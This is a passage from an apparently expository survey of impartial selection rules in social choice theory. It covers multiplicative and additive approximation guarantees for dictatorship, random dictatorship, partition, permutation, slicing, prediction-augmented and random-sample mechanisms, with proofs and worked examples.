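Alon and colleagues judge an impartial rule by the share of the highest score that it is sure to secure. Write Δ for the highest score at a profile. A rule has a *multiplicative guarantee* of α if the winner's expected score is at least αΔ at every profile where somebody has a vote. With a guarantee of 1/2, for example, the winner has on average at least half as many nominations as the most popular agent. The average is over the rule's own coin tosses and not over profiles, so a single bad profile is enough to lower the guarantee. Plurality has a guarantee of 1, the highest possible, but it isn't impartial. (Alon and colleagues turn the fraction upside down, so what they call an approximation ratio of 4 is a guarantee of 1/4.)

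### Deterministic rules

Holzman and Moulin's unanimity theorem limits what a deterministic rule can guarantee with single nominations. If the rule sometimes chooses an agent with no votes, its guarantee is 0, because somebody else must have a vote. Otherwise, the theorem implies that the rule sometimes chooses an agent with one vote over a unanimous favourite with n − 1, so its guarantee is at most 1/(n − 1).

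A dictatorship, where one fixed agent's nominee always wins, reaches this limit. The winner always has at least one vote, and nobody can have more than n − 1, so the guarantee is 1/(n − 1), or 1/9 for a group of ten.

By this measure, a dictatorship is better than the partition methods, which have a guarantee of 0 because their default agent can win without any votes. The multiplicative guarantee depends only on the worst profile, however rare. Few groups would agree with that ranking, because the partition methods choose the default agent only when every district is deadlocked, whereas under a dictatorship one person always decides.

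If agents may abstain, even 1/(n − 1) cannot be guaranteed. Alon and colleagues show this with two agents who nominate each other while everyone else abstains. At least one of the two loses, say agent 2. If agent 2 withdraws its vote for agent 1, it still loses by impartiality, but it now has the only vote, so the winner has none. The guarantee is therefore 0, and Alon and colleagues prove that it stays 0 for any fixed number of winners smaller than n.

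### Random dictatorship in a large group

Randomized rules can do better. Even drawing an agent at random without looking at the ballots has a guarantee of 1/n, since the most popular agent wins with that probability. Under random dictatorship, which does use the votes, an agent with score s wins with probability s/n, so the winner's expected score is the sum of the squared scores divided by n.

Suppose that one agent has √n votes and the remaining n − √n votes all go to different agents. The expected score is then

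(n + n − √n)/n = 2 − 1/√n.

In a group of 10,000, the member with the most votes has 100, while the member selected has 1.99 on average. Selecting a member at random, without using the ballots, would give an average of 1 vote.

No other profile is worse for random dictatorship in such a group. For a given top score Δ, the sum of squares is smallest when nobody else has more than one vote, which makes the winner's expected share of the top score

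Δ/n + 1/Δ − 1/n.

The guarantee is the smallest value of this expression over all possible Δ, which is about 2/√n in large groups. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* gives it as 1/2 + 1/n for groups of up to five, which is 5/6 for three agents and 7/10 for five. It drops to exactly 1/2 with twelve agents and is lower in any larger group.

Under random dictatorship, a leader with 1% of a large vote wins only 1% of the time, even if nobody else has more than a single vote. This weakens the case for random dictatorship based on Mackenzie's axioms and those of Edelman and Por.

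### Dividing the group into voters and candidates

Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the votes of people who cannot win. Their *2-partition mechanism* tosses a fair coin to make each agent either a voter or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from voters wins. If everyone becomes a voter, the mechanism draws a winner at random.

The rule is impartial because candidates' ballots don't count. A voter can win only if there are no candidates, and in that case no ballot has any effect.

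To prove that the guarantee is 1/4, take an agent with the top score, Δ. This agent is a candidate with probability 1/2. If so, each of the agent's Δ supporters is a voter with probability 1/2, so on average Δ/2 of their nominations count. The winner has at least as many counted nominations as this agent. The winner's expected score is therefore at least 1/2 × Δ/2 = Δ/4.

The guarantee depends on the split being random. If a designer fixed the two halves in advance, all the arrows might run between members of the same half, in which case none of the votes would count. The guarantee would therefore be 0.

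When only one agent votes and names one other, the share really is about 1/4 in a large group. The nominee must be a candidate and the supporter a voter, apart from a small chance that the nominee wins by luck. *Optimal Impartial Selection*, by Felix Fischer and Max Klimm, shows that this is the only kind of profile where the mechanism does so badly. For an even top score Δ, they prove that the winner's expected share is at least

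1/2 − C(Δ, Δ/2)/2^(Δ+2),

where C(Δ, Δ/2) is the number of ways to choose half of Δ supporters. This is 3/8 for a top score of 2 and about 0.44 for a top score of 10, and it approaches 1/2 as the score grows. It cannot go beyond 1/2, because an agent who has all the votes still has to become a candidate, and the coin makes that agent a voter half the time.

### The ceiling of one half

No impartial rule can guarantee more than 1/2 of the top score if agents may abstain. Alon and colleagues prove this with two agents who nominate each other while everyone else abstains, as in the argument for deterministic rules. The two agents' chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one of them has a chance of at most 1/2. If that agent withdraws its nomination, its chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but it now has the only vote. The winner's expected score is then at most 1/2, while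 the top score is 1.

This left a gap between 1/4 and 1/2. Alon and colleagues conjectured that some rule reaches 1/2, and they tried a rule that removes agents one at a time. It first removes a random agent, then repeatedly removes whoever has the fewest votes from the agents already removed. The last agent left wins. This rule, the *sliding partition*, does very well on some difficult profiles, but they constructed a profile on which it fails badly.

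### The permutation mechanism

Fischer and Klimm proved the conjecture with the *permutation mechanism*, which also goes through the agents one at a time, but in random order.

1. Put the agents in a queue in random order. The first agent in the queue is the provisional leader, with a tally of 0.
2. Move to the next agent. Count this newcomer's votes from everyone earlier in the queue except the current leader.
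3. If the count is at least as high as the leader's tally, the newcomer becomes the leader. The old leader's ballot now counts too, so the new leader's tally is the number of votes from everyone earlier in the queue.
4. If the count is lower, the leader stays, with the same tally. Either way, return to step 2 until the queue ends. The last leader wins.

An agent's ballot counts only after that agent can no longer win. It has no effect before the agent's turn or while the agent leads, and an agent who fails to take the lead, or loses it, cannot win later. The rule is therefore impartial.

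In the earlier example of a tie, agents 1 and 4 nominate 2, agents 2 and 3 nominate 1, and agent 5 nominates 3. Suppose the queue is 3, 4, 2, 1, 5. Agent 3 starts as the leader.

| Newcomer | Leader and tally before | Newcomer's count | Leader and tally after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, with 0 | 0 | 4, with 0 |
| 2 | 4, with 0 | 0 | 2, with 1 |
| 1 | 2, with 1 | 1 | 1, with 2 |
| 5 | 1, with 2 | 0 | 1, with 2 |

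When agent 2's turn comes, its supporter, agent 4, is leading, so that vote doesn't count yet. Agent 2 still takes the lead because its count of 0 matches the leader's tally. Agent 4 is now out, and its vote brings agent 2's tally to 1. Agent 1 then overtakes agent 2 in the same way and wins with both votes cast for it.

A different queue can produce a worse winner. With the order 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, agent 2 takes the lead with agent 1's vote, but agent 4's vote comes too late to help. Agent 5's vote then brings agent 3 level with agent 2, and agent 3 wins with a score of only 1. Agent 3 wins in 22 of the 120 possible queues, and agent 1 or agent 2 wins in the other 98. The winner's expected score is about 1.82, or 91% of the top score.

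### Why the permutation mechanism reaches one half

Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014), in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*, give a short proof that the guarantee is 1/2. Let v be an agent with the top score, Δ, and suppose that j of v's supporters come before v in the queue. When v's turn comes, v's count is at least j − 1, since at most one of these supporters can be the current leader. There are two possibilities:

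- If v takes the lead, all j votes count, and v's tally is j.
- If v doesn't take the lead, the leader's tally must be higher than v's count, so it is at least j.

Either way, the leader has a tally of at least j. The leading tally never falls when the lead changes, so the final winner has a score of at least j. In a random queue, v is equally likely to have any position relative to its Δ supporters, so j is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to Δ, and its average is Δ/2.

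This guarantee depends on letting a newcomer who ties the leader take the lead. If a newcomer had to beat the leader's tally, v could fail to take the lead with a count of j − 1 against a tally of j − 1, and the proof would give a guarantee one vote lower.

When only one vote is cast, the share is exactly 1/2. If the voter comes before the nominee in the queue, the nominee takes the lead with a count of 1 and keeps it. Otherwise everybody has a count of 0, each newcomer replaces the leader, and the last agent in the queue wins.

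Fischer and Klimm originally reached the result by dividing the agents into k groups instead of two. Their *k-partition mechanism* goes through the groups in order, keeping a provisional leader and counting votes from more groups as it proceeds. They prove a guarantee of (k − 1)/(2k), which is 1/3 for three groups and 9/20 for ten. With very many groups, almost every agent is alone in a group, and the rule becomes the permutation mechanism.

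The permutation mechanism achieves the higher guarantee but gives voters less privacy, because it has to process ballots one at a time. A rule with fewer, larger groups can process many ballots together without revealing who cast which vote. Fischer and Klimm ask whether a rule could combine a guarantee of 1/2 with more anonymity.

### Bounds for single nominations

The ceiling of 1/2 relies on a profile in which all but one agent abstain. With single nominations, everyone votes, so the arrows always contain a cycle. Whatever the order of the queue, some agent in the cycle has a supporter ahead of them, so the final leader has a tally of at least 1.

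If the top score is 1, every agent receives one vote and any winner is optimal. If it is 2, both of the top agent's supporters come before that agent with probability 1/3, which ensures a winner with two votes. The winner's expected score is therefore at least 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3, or 2/3 of the top score. For top scores of 3 or more, Fischer and Klimm could prove only a share of 67/108, or about 0.620. They also showed that the permutation mechanism cannot guarantee more than 2/3. If n − 1 agents nominate one another in a long circle and the last agent nominates agent 1, then agent 1 has two votes. But unless both supporters come before agent 1, an agent later in the queue will almost certainly match its tally and take the lead.

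*Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* closed this gap in 2023 by proving that the guarantee is exactly 2/3. For any even top score Δ, the permutation mechanism secures a share of

(3Δ + 2)/(4Δ + 4).

For an odd top score of 3 or more, the share is the same as for the even number just below it. The share is 0.7 for a top score of 4 and about 0.73 for a top score of 10.

Both proofs use an adversary who sets the tallies of the top agent's rivals. High tallies help the adversary when the top agent has many supporters ahead of it in the queue, because they can keep that agent from winning. When few supporters are ahead, high tallies hurt the adversary, because they ensure that whoever wins instead has a good score. Fischer and Klimm's proof lets the adversary choose different tallies for each order of the other agents, which is more freedom than any real profile allows.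 The 2023 proof removes this freedom by fixing how likely the rivals are to reach each tally. It then shows that a rival is at least as likely to reach a given tally when the top agent has fewer than that many supporters ahead of it as when it has exactly that many. This step requires single nominations, because a supporter of the top agent then can't also nominate a rival.

The same paper shows that the permutation mechanism isn't the best possible rule for single nominations. It constructs a better one, with a guarantee of 2105/3147, or about 0.669. For groups of up to five, the new rule is random dictatorship. For larger groups, it uses the permutation mechanism with probability 825/1049 and a different rule the rest of the time.

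That other rule starts from Tamura's variant of plurality, in which an agent qualifies if it would lead without its own ballot. At most two agents can qualify, and each gets a probability of 1/2. The 2023 version raises the leader's probability to 3/4 if, without its own ballot, the leader would be at least two votes ahead of everyone else. For a particular tie-breaking order, the probabilities can add up to 5/4, so the rule averages over a random order and its reverse, which keeps the total to at most 1. When the total is less than 1, a randomly drawn default agent gets the remaining probability, by the procedure described earlier.

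The combination works because the two rules do badly at different profiles. The permutation mechanism secures at least 31/45 of the top score, or about 0.689, except at profiles where the top score is 2 or 3 and nobody but the leader has more than one vote. The other rule secures more than 2/3 at those profiles, although it is weaker elsewhere. The combination improves on 2/3 by only about 0.002, but this proves that 2/3 is not the limit.

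A simple proof also shows that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4. Suppose there are four agents. Agents 1 and 3 nominate each other, agent 2 nominates 3, and agent 4 nominates 1. Agents 1 and 3 can't both have a chance above 1/2. By symmetry, suppose agent 1's chance is at most 1/2, and it switches its vote from agent 3 to agent 2. Its chance stays the same, but it now has two votes and nobody else has more than one. The winner's expected score is at most 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 3/2, which is 3/4 of the top score. In a group of six or more, the additional agents can nominate one another in a separate circle.

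By comparing more profiles, *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* lowers the ceiling for groups of six or more to

(3n³ − 19n² + 30n − 4)/(4n(n − 2)(n − 4)).

The ceiling is lowest for seven agents, at 76/105, or about 0.724. The best guarantee any rule can offer for groups of every size therefore lies between 0.669 and 0.724. The ceiling rises towards 3/4 as the group grows, and nobody has ruled out a rule that comes arbitrarily close to 3/4 for large groups. The paper also corrects Fischer and Klimm, who had stated slightly higher ceilings without proof and claimed that these were exact for groups of up to nine.

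### Leaders with many votes

All these ceilings come from profiles where the top score is 1 or 2. Bousquet and colleagues argue that we can learn little from such profiles about a large election, where the most popular agent would normally have more support. They looked at what happens when the top score is high.

For the permutation mechanism, the share rises to about 3/4, even when agents may abstain. To see why, leave the top agent out of the queue and run the mechanism on the rest. Suppose the final tally is a fraction c of Δ. Now put the top agent back at a random position. When Δ is large, the share of its supporters ahead of it is close to its relative position in the queue, so it wins with a probability of about 1 − c. If it doesn't win, the winner still has a score of at least cΔ. The expected share of the top score is therefore at least about

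(1 − c) + c² = 3/4 + (c − 1/2)²,

which is never below 3/4.

More votes don't raise the worst-case share any further. Suppose the top agent has Δ votes and a very large number of other agents have Δ/2 each. One of these rivals will almost certainly have all its supporters ahead of it, giving it a tally of Δ/2. The top agent can then win only if at least about half its own supporters come before it, which happens about half the time. Otherwise the winner has only half the top score, so the average share is 3/4.

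A random queue may place a strong candidate early, before most of its supporters' votes count. Bousquet and colleagues' *slicing mechanism* uses some of the votes to choose a better order. It has three phases and a small parameter ε, such as 1/10.

1. **Sampling.** Each agent joins a sample with probability ε. Members of the sample cannot win. The rule estimates every other agent's score by taking the agent's votes from the sample and dividing by ε. With ε = 1/10, an agent with seven votes from the sample has an estimated score of 70.
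2. **Slicing.** The rule sorts the agents outside the sample into about 1/ε² slices by estimated score.
3. **Election.** The rule goes through the slices from the lowest estimates to the highest and opens ballots as it goes. Opening an agent's ballot rules that agent out. In each slice, the rule first opens most of the ballots at random. It then picks a provisional leader, who is the agent with the most votes on open ballots among those still in the running. It opens the remaining ballots in the slice, except the leader's, and checks whether somebody else now leads. The leader after the last slice wins.

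The slicing mechanism is impartial. Members of the sample decide the order but cannot win, so they gain nothing by voting dishonestly. The mechanism uses anyone else's ballot only after ruling out that person as the winner.

To see why the rule chooses well, suppose agent x has the top score. If most of x's supporters are in lower slices than x, the rule has opened nearly all their ballots by the time it reaches x's slice, so whoever is leading then must have almost as many votes as x. If many of x's supporters are in the same slice as x or the next one, the rule may open their ballots too late to help x. But those supporters must have scores close to Δ, or their estimates would have put them in a lower slice. The rule keeps a few of them eligible when it opens most of the slice, so it can choose one of them, or somebody at least as good, with little loss in score.

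Both cases depend on accurate estimates near x and on x being outside the sample. Bousquet and colleagues show that, when the top score is high enough, the winner's score is at least (1 − 5ε)Δ with probability at least 1 − 3ε. The expected share of the top score is therefore at least 1 − 8ε, which gets as close to 1 as desired when ε is small enough. The top score required depends on ε but not on the size of the group.

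The proof guarantees much less for real elections than this suggests, because the top score it requires grows in proportion to 1/ε⁸. Securing even half the top score requires ε = 1/16, and the constants in the proof then require a leader with about ten trillion votes. Bousquet and colleagues did not try to improve the constants, and the rule may work well with far fewer votes. Their result still shows that an impartial rule need not lose a fixed fraction of a high top score. *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* restates the result as a loss of at most the order of n^(8/9) votes, which becomes small relative to n as the group grows.

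### Using a prediction

A group may have a prediction of who will get the most nominations, perhaps from an outside expert or a language model that has no vote. In October 2025, Cembrano and colleagues asked how much an impartial rule can gain from such a prediction. The rule receives the predicted agent's name along with the ballots, with no guarantee that the prediction is right.

The *consistency* of such a rule is the share of the top score it guarantees when the predicted agent has the top score. Its *robustness* is the share it guarantees whatever the prediction. A rule that always gives the prize to the predicted agent has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0. The ordinary permutation mechanism ignores the prediction, so its consistency and robustness are both 1/2 if agents may abstain.

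Cembrano and colleagues obtain the guarantees in between by moving the predicted agent towards the back of the queue, where more of its supporters' votes will count. Each of the other agents draws a random number between 0 and 1, while the predicted agent receives a fixed number ρ between 1/2 and 1. The permutation mechanism then processes the agents from the lowest number to the highest. On average, a fraction ρ of the predicted agent's supporters come before it, so the consistency is ρ.

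The drawback is that the predicted agent's own vote is less likely to count. If another agent has the top score, each of that agent's ordinary supporters comes before it with probability 1/2, but the predicted agent does so with probability only 1 − ρ. In the worst case, the predicted agent is the top scorer's only supporter, so the robustness is 1 − ρ.

When agents may abstain, no impartial rule can offer a better combination, because consistency and robustness cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose agents 1 and 2 nominate each other, everyone else abstains, and the prediction names agent 1. If agent 1 withdraws its vote, it has the only nomination and the prediction is right, so its chance of winning must be at least the rule's consistency. If agent 2 withdraws instead, it has the only nomination and the prediction is wrong, so its chance must be at least the rule's robustness. By impartiality,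 neither agent's chance changes when it withdraws its own vote, so both bounds also hold when both agents vote. Since at most one agent can win, the two chances add up to at most 1, and so do consistency and robustness.

A simpler rule achieves the same combinations by tossing a biased coin to decide whether to choose the predicted agent or run the ordinary permutation mechanism. Cembrano and colleagues prefer to move the predicted agent in the queue because this works better in large groups when the prediction is wrong and all the other agents nominate the same person. The simpler rule rejects this favourite whenever the coin selects the predicted agent, however large the group is. The queue rejects the favourite only if they come first, which is unlikely in a large group.

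A prediction is much more useful with single nominations. Putting the predicted agent last in the queue gives a consistency of 1, because all its supporters come before it. Cembrano and colleagues prove that the robustness is still 1/2, while the ordinary mechanism guarantees 2/3. The worst case is again when the predicted agent votes for the true leader, because the last agent's vote never counts. But with single nominations, that vote can't be the true leader's only one unless every agent receives one vote, in which case any winner has the top score.

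The loss from a wrong prediction shrinks quickly as the top score rises. The table shows the share of the top score that each version secures with single nominations.

| Top score | Ordinary permutation mechanism | Predicted agent last, prediction right | Predicted agent last, any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.727 | 1 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 0.748 | 1 | 0.745 |

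A group that trusts its prediction less can choose between the two versions at random. If it puts the predicted agent last with probability ρ, the consistency is 2/3 + ρ/3 and the robustness is 2/3 − ρ/6. For example, ρ = 1/2 gives a consistency of 5/6 and a robustness of 7/12.

With single nominations, consistency and robustness can add up to at most 3/2. The proof uses the same four-agent profile as the ceiling of 3/4. Suppose agent 1 is the predicted winner. If agent 1 switches its vote to agent 2, agent 1 becomes the sole leader and the prediction is right. If agent 3 instead switches its vote to agent 4, agent 3 becomes the sole leader and the prediction is wrong. In each case the leader has two votes and nobody else has more than one, so a rule that secures a share α must choose the leader with a probability of at least 2α − 1. Under an impartial rule, agents can't change their own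 chances by switching their votes, so agents 1 and 3 have these same chances in the original profile. There the two chances add up to at most 1, which gives the limit of 3/2.

Putting the predicted agent last reaches this limit, so no rule with a consistency of 1 can be more robust. Better rules may exist for groups that rely less on the prediction. With a fair coin, for instance, consistency and robustness add up to 17/12, which is 1/12 below the limit.

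If the predicted agent's score is a fraction η below the top score, a rule with consistency α still secures at least α(1 − η) of the top score, or its robustness if that is higher. For example, if each agent nominates one other and the predicted agent is last in the order, predicting someone with 90% of the leader's votes secures at least 90% of the top score.

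## Additive loss and selection by a random sample

Every ceiling in the previous section comes from a profile where the leader has one or two votes. By the multiplicative measure, a rule that picks an agent with one vote over an agent with two loses half the top score, though few groups would mind much. The measure also cannot meaningfully distinguish between deterministic rules, as Cembrano and colleagues point out, since even a dictatorship has the best possible guarantee.

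Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas proposed subtracting instead of dividing. In *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, they measure a rule by the largest value, over all profiles, of

Δ − (the winner's expected score),

where Δ is again the highest score. This is the rule's *additive loss*. If nobody wins, the winner's score counts as 0.

The two measures differ most when the leader has many votes. The table shows the winner's lowest possible expected score under a rule with a multiplicative guarantee of 1/2 and under one with an additive loss of 10.

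| Top score | Multiplicative guarantee of 1/2 | Additive loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 250 | 490 |

At a top score of 2, an additive loss of 10 promises nothing. At 500, it promises 98% of the top score.

A small additive loss also makes a clear leader certain or likely to win. If a deterministic rule loses at most 10 votes, an agent who leads by 11 must win, because any other choice would lose at least 11 votes. If a randomized rule loses at most 10 votes in expectation, an agent who leads by 100 wins at least 90% of the time.

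The additive measure also has a weakness, because it ignores how many votes the leader has. The loss is 2 both when the winner has no votes and the leader has two, and when the winner has 498 and the leader has 500. In a group of ten, nobody can have more than nine votes, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 10 holds whoever wins.

### What deterministic rules lose

With single nominations, a constant rule can lose n − 1 votes, since everyone else may nominate the same losing agent while the winner has no votes. A dictatorship can lose n − 2 votes when everyone else nominates the dictator, who cannot win, and the dictator's nominee wins with one vote.

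Holzman and Moulin's rule, majority with default, ignores the default agent's ballot and requires ⌈n/2⌉ of the other votes to elect anyone else. It loses at most ⌈n/2⌉ votes. If an agent reaches the threshold, nobody else can have more votes, so there is no loss. If the default agent wins, every other agent has at most ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 counted votes, plus possibly the default agent's ignored vote. The loss can reach ⌈n/2⌉ because the default agent may have no votes.

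The additive measure thus ranks majority with default above the dictatorship, reversing the earlier ranking. The partition methods still do badly, though. Suppose the districts are again {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, with agent 4 as the default. Agents 1 to 4 nominate 5, agent 5 nominates 6, agent 6 nominates 7 and agent 7 nominates 5. Neither district has a local winner, so agent 4 wins with no votes while agent 5 loses with five. The loss can reach n − 2 in the same way in any group with a district of three.

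The unanimity theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable. When there are at least four agents and each nominates one other, every impartial deterministic rule that always picks a winner violates one of the two unanimity conditions at some profile.

- If it chooses an agent with no votes, the n votes are divided among the other n − 1 agents. At least one of them has two votes or more, so the loss is at least 2.
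- If it rejects a unanimous favourite, the favourite has n − 1 votes and the winner at most one. The loss is at least n − 2, which is 2 or more when n is at least 4.

Every such rule therefore loses at least 2 votes. For four agents, this limit is exact, because a dictatorship and majority with default both lose 2. For larger groups, there is a wide gap between this limit and n/2. Cembrano and colleagues later narrowed the gap for groups that may withhold the prize, using a deterministic rule that loses at most a constant times √n votes. In 2019, only randomized rules were known to have a loss this small.

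### Letting a sample choose the candidates

The *random k-sample mechanism* is for single nominations. It works in three steps.

1. Draw an agent at random k times, putting each one back before the next draw. The agents drawn form the sample.
2. The candidates are the agents outside the sample whom somebody in the sample nominates.
3. Discard the candidates' ballots. The candidate with the most votes on the remaining ballots wins. If there are no candidates, nobody wins.

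In the five-agent example, agents 1 and 4 nominate agent 2, agents 2 and 3 nominate agent 1, and agent 5 nominates agent 3. If the sample is agents 4 and 5, the candidates are agents 2 and 3. The ballots of agents 1, 4 and 5 count, and agent 2 wins by two votes to one. If the sample is agents 1 and 2, who nominate each other, there are no candidates.

The mechanism is impartial because the draw doesn't depend on the votes and an agent in the sample cannot win. An agent outside the sample cannot affect who the candidates are, and if that agent is a candidate, the rule discards their ballot. If there are no candidates, a group that must award the prize can give it to a random agent outside the sample. This preserves impartiality because only the sample's votes determine whether there are candidates.

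With a single draw, the only candidate is the nominee of the agent drawn, so the mechanism is random dictatorship. More draws make it more likely that a popular agent becomes a candidate, and the group's other votes then help decide among the candidates.

### Why the loss is of order √n

Let u be an agent with the top score, Δ. To become a candidate, u must stay out of the sample and have at least one supporter in it. The probability of this is

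[1 − (1 − Δ/(n − 1))^k] × (1 − 1/n)^k.

The first factor is the probability that at least one of the k draws picks a supporter, given that no draw picks u. The second is the probability that no draw picks u.

If u is a candidate, the rule may still discard some of u's votes, because other candidates may have nominated u. But each agent in the sample nominates only one agent, so there are at most k candidates, and u loses at most k votes. The winner has at least as many counted votes as u, so its score is at least Δ − k.

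The probability that u is in the sample is at most k/n. Since u has fewer than n votes, this costs at most another k votes on average. Combining these facts, the paper bounds the loss by

2k + (Δ − 2k)(1 − Δ/(n − 1))^k.

The second term is the cost of drawing none of u's supporters. It is small for a very popular agent, whose supporters are hard to miss, and also for an agent with few votes, who is no great loss. It is largest when Δ = (n − 1 + 2k²)/(k + 1), where Δ − 2k equals (n + 1)/(k + 1) − 2. Replacing the power by 1, which can only increase the bound, gives

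loss ≤ 2(k − 1) + (n + 1)/(k + 1).

A larger sample increases the first term and reduces the second. They balance when k is about √(n/2), which makes the bound about 2.8√n.

For a group of 100 and k = 7, the bound is 12 + 101/8, or about 24.6 votes. This is no better than random dictatorship, which loses at most 24.5 votes, when the leader has about half the votes and nobody else has more than one. But replacing the power with 1 in the proof makes the bound much looser. At the score that maximises the second term, the power is only about 0.135, and keeping it lowers the bound to about 15.4.

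In a larger group, even the looser bound is far better than the losses of the earlier rules.

| Rule for single nominations | Largest loss, n = 100 | Largest loss, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 98 | 9,998 |
| Majority with default | 50 | 5,000 |
| Random dictatorship | 24.5 | 2,499.5 |
| Random k-sample | at most 24.6 (k = 7) | at most 279 (k = 70) |

If a leader has a fixed share of the votes, such as 10%, a loss of order √n becomes negligible as the group grows, so the winner's expected share of the top score approaches 1. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a leader with only about √n votes, but the mechanism can still do well. In the previous section, random dictatorship gave an expected score of 1.99 in a group of 10,000 where one agent had 100 votes and nobody else had more than one. With 70 draws, the sample includes one of that agent's supporters about half the time.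 When it does, the agent wins, so the expected score is about 51.

### Several nominations per voter

The limit on the number of candidates depends on single nominations. If agents may nominate as many others as they like, one agent in the sample could make everyone else a candidate by nominating them all, and the rule would then discard nearly all the ballots.

The *simple k-sample mechanism* avoids this by counting only the sample's ballots. It draws k times as before, and the agent outside the sample with the most nominations from the sample wins. An agent drawn twice has their ballot counted twice. Nobody in the sample can win and nobody else's ballot counts, so the rule is impartial. It resembles the 2-partition mechanism of Alon and colleagues, but with a sample that becomes a smaller and smaller part of the group as the group grows. (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas later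 renamed their two mechanisms Sample and Vote and Sample and Poll.)

In the talk *Impartial Selection, Additive Approximation Guarantees, and Priors*, Caragiannis (2021) explains the choice of k as a compromise. The sample should be small enough that it is unlikely to contain the most popular agent, but large enough to reveal who that agent is.

To find the right size, compare the leader u with a rival who is more than k votes behind. Each draw adds 1 to u's lead in the sample if the agent drawn nominates u but not the rival, subtracts 1 if it is the other way round, and otherwise changes nothing. A gap of more than k votes among n agents gives u an average gain of at least k/n per draw, so u's expected lead after k draws is at least k²/n. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its average, then gives

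probability that the rival draws level or overtakes ≤ exp(−k³/(2n²)).

There are fewer than n such rivals, and choosing one of them costs fewer than n votes. All these mistakes together therefore cost at most n² exp(−k³/(2n²)) votes on average. If k³ = 4n² ln n, the exponential is 1/n² and the cost is one vote. Solving for k gives

k = 4^(1/3) n^(2/3) (ln n)^(1/3),

rounded up to a whole number. The total loss is at most 2k + 1. The rule may choose somebody up to k votes behind u, and the risk of drawing u into the sample costs up to k more.

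The loss therefore grows more slowly than the group, but this bound is useful only for very large groups. For n = 100, it exceeds 99, the largest loss any rule can have. For n = 1,000, k is 303 and the bound is 607. The permutation mechanism, which secures about three quarters of the top score when that score is high, loses about n/4 votes at worst. The bound for the simple k-sample mechanism is lower than this only in groups of more than about 20,000. For a million agents, it is about 76,000 votes, or 7.6% of the group.

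In 2021, Caragiannis listed two open questions about these losses. One was whether a randomized rule could improve on n^(2/3) (ln n)^(1/3) for multiple nominations. The other was whether any impartial rule could keep the loss below a fixed number of votes, however large the group.

### The sample cannot depend on the votes

Both mechanisms draw their samples without looking at the ballots. Using the ballots to choose a sample of agents who have little chance of winning would seem better, because it would remove the risk of putting the leader in the sample.

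To find out whether this is possible, *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* defines a broad class of rules called *sample mechanisms*. A sample mechanism chooses a sample of agents, which may depend on the votes, and then picks a winner from the agents outside the sample whom its members nominate. *Strong* sample mechanisms "select the sample set impartially", in Caragiannis's words, which means that no member of the sample can change it by voting differently.

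Here is a strong sample mechanism for four agents. The sample is agent 1, unless agent 3 nominates agent 1, in which case the sample is agent 2. Whoever the sampled agent nominates wins. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can influence who is in the sample, but agent 3 can. Suppose agent 1 nominates agent 3 and agent 2 nominates agent 4. Agent 3 loses by nominating agent 1 and wins by nominating anyone else, so the mechanism isn't impartial.

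The paper proves that this problem is general. With single nominations, an impartial deterministic strong sample mechanism must use the same sample at every profile. The proof assumes that the rule picks a winner whenever someone in the sample nominates someone outside it. Some such condition is necessary because a rule that never awards the prize is impartial however it chooses the sample.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that agent u can change the sample from S to T by switching from ballot A to ballot B. Then u is in neither sample, since an agent in the sample cannot change it. Suppose also that S contains an agent s who isn't in T (otherwise we can swap the names of the samples and of the ballots), and that nobody outside S nominates u.

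1. Let every other member of S nominate s, and let s nominate u. Under ballot A, the sample is still S, because only its own members have changed their votes. Agent u is the only candidate and wins.
2. By impartiality, u must also win under ballot B. Since only s nominates u, the sample under B must now contain s. But it cannot contain all of S. If it did, the members of S could return to their old votes without changing the sample, so T would have contained s. Some other member of S, say v, is therefore missing from the sample under B.
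3. Now let s nominate v, and let v nominate u. Under ballot A, the sample is still S, and u wins with v's vote. Under ballot B, the switch by s leaves the sample unchanged, and v cannot join it by changing v's own vote. Agent u's only supporter is therefore outside the sample, so u cannot win.

Agent u now wins with one ballot and loses with the other, which contradicts impartiality. Induction on the number of votes for u covers profiles where agents outside S also nominate u.

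### What sampling must cost

A deterministic rule with a fixed sample performs badly in the worst case. If everyone else nominates an agent v in the sample, v has n − 1 votes but cannot win, and nobody else has more than one. The loss is at least n − 2, so no deterministic rule of this kind can improve on a dictatorship, where the sample is a single agent.

A randomized strong sample mechanism chooses at random among deterministic ones. If each of those is impartial, the theorem applies to them all, so each agent's probability of being in the sample does not depend on the profile.

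If some agent is in the sample with probability at least 1/√n, consider the case where everyone else nominates that agent. Whenever the agent is in the sample, the winner has at most one vote, while that agent has n − 1. The expected loss is therefore at least (n − 2)/√n, or nearly √n.

Suppose every agent is sampled with probability below 1/√n, and the leader has √n/2 votes while nobody else has more than one. The probability that the sample contains any of the leader's supporters is at most √n/2 × 1/√n = 1/2. The leader therefore wins at most half the time, and the expected loss is at least √n/4 − 1/2.

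A loss of order √n is therefore unavoidable in this class, and the random k-sample mechanism is the best possible up to a constant factor. The constants in the two bounds are still far apart. For 10,000 agents, the lower bound on the loss is 24.5 votes, while the mechanism's loss is guaranteed to be at most 279.

The class of strong sample mechanisms leaves out many impartial rules. Majority with default isn't a sample mechanism, because its default agent can win without receiving any votes. Its additive loss is only about n/2, compared with n − 2 for deterministic strong sample mechanisms. The class also excludes the permutation and slicing mechanisms, and sample mechanisms in which members of the sample can influence who else is in it. The paper calls characterising all sample mechanisms an "outstanding" problem. The theorem covers only single nominations. For multiple nominations, the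 paper proves that a deterministic rule that always picks a winner must have an additive loss of at least 3.

### Knowing something about the voters

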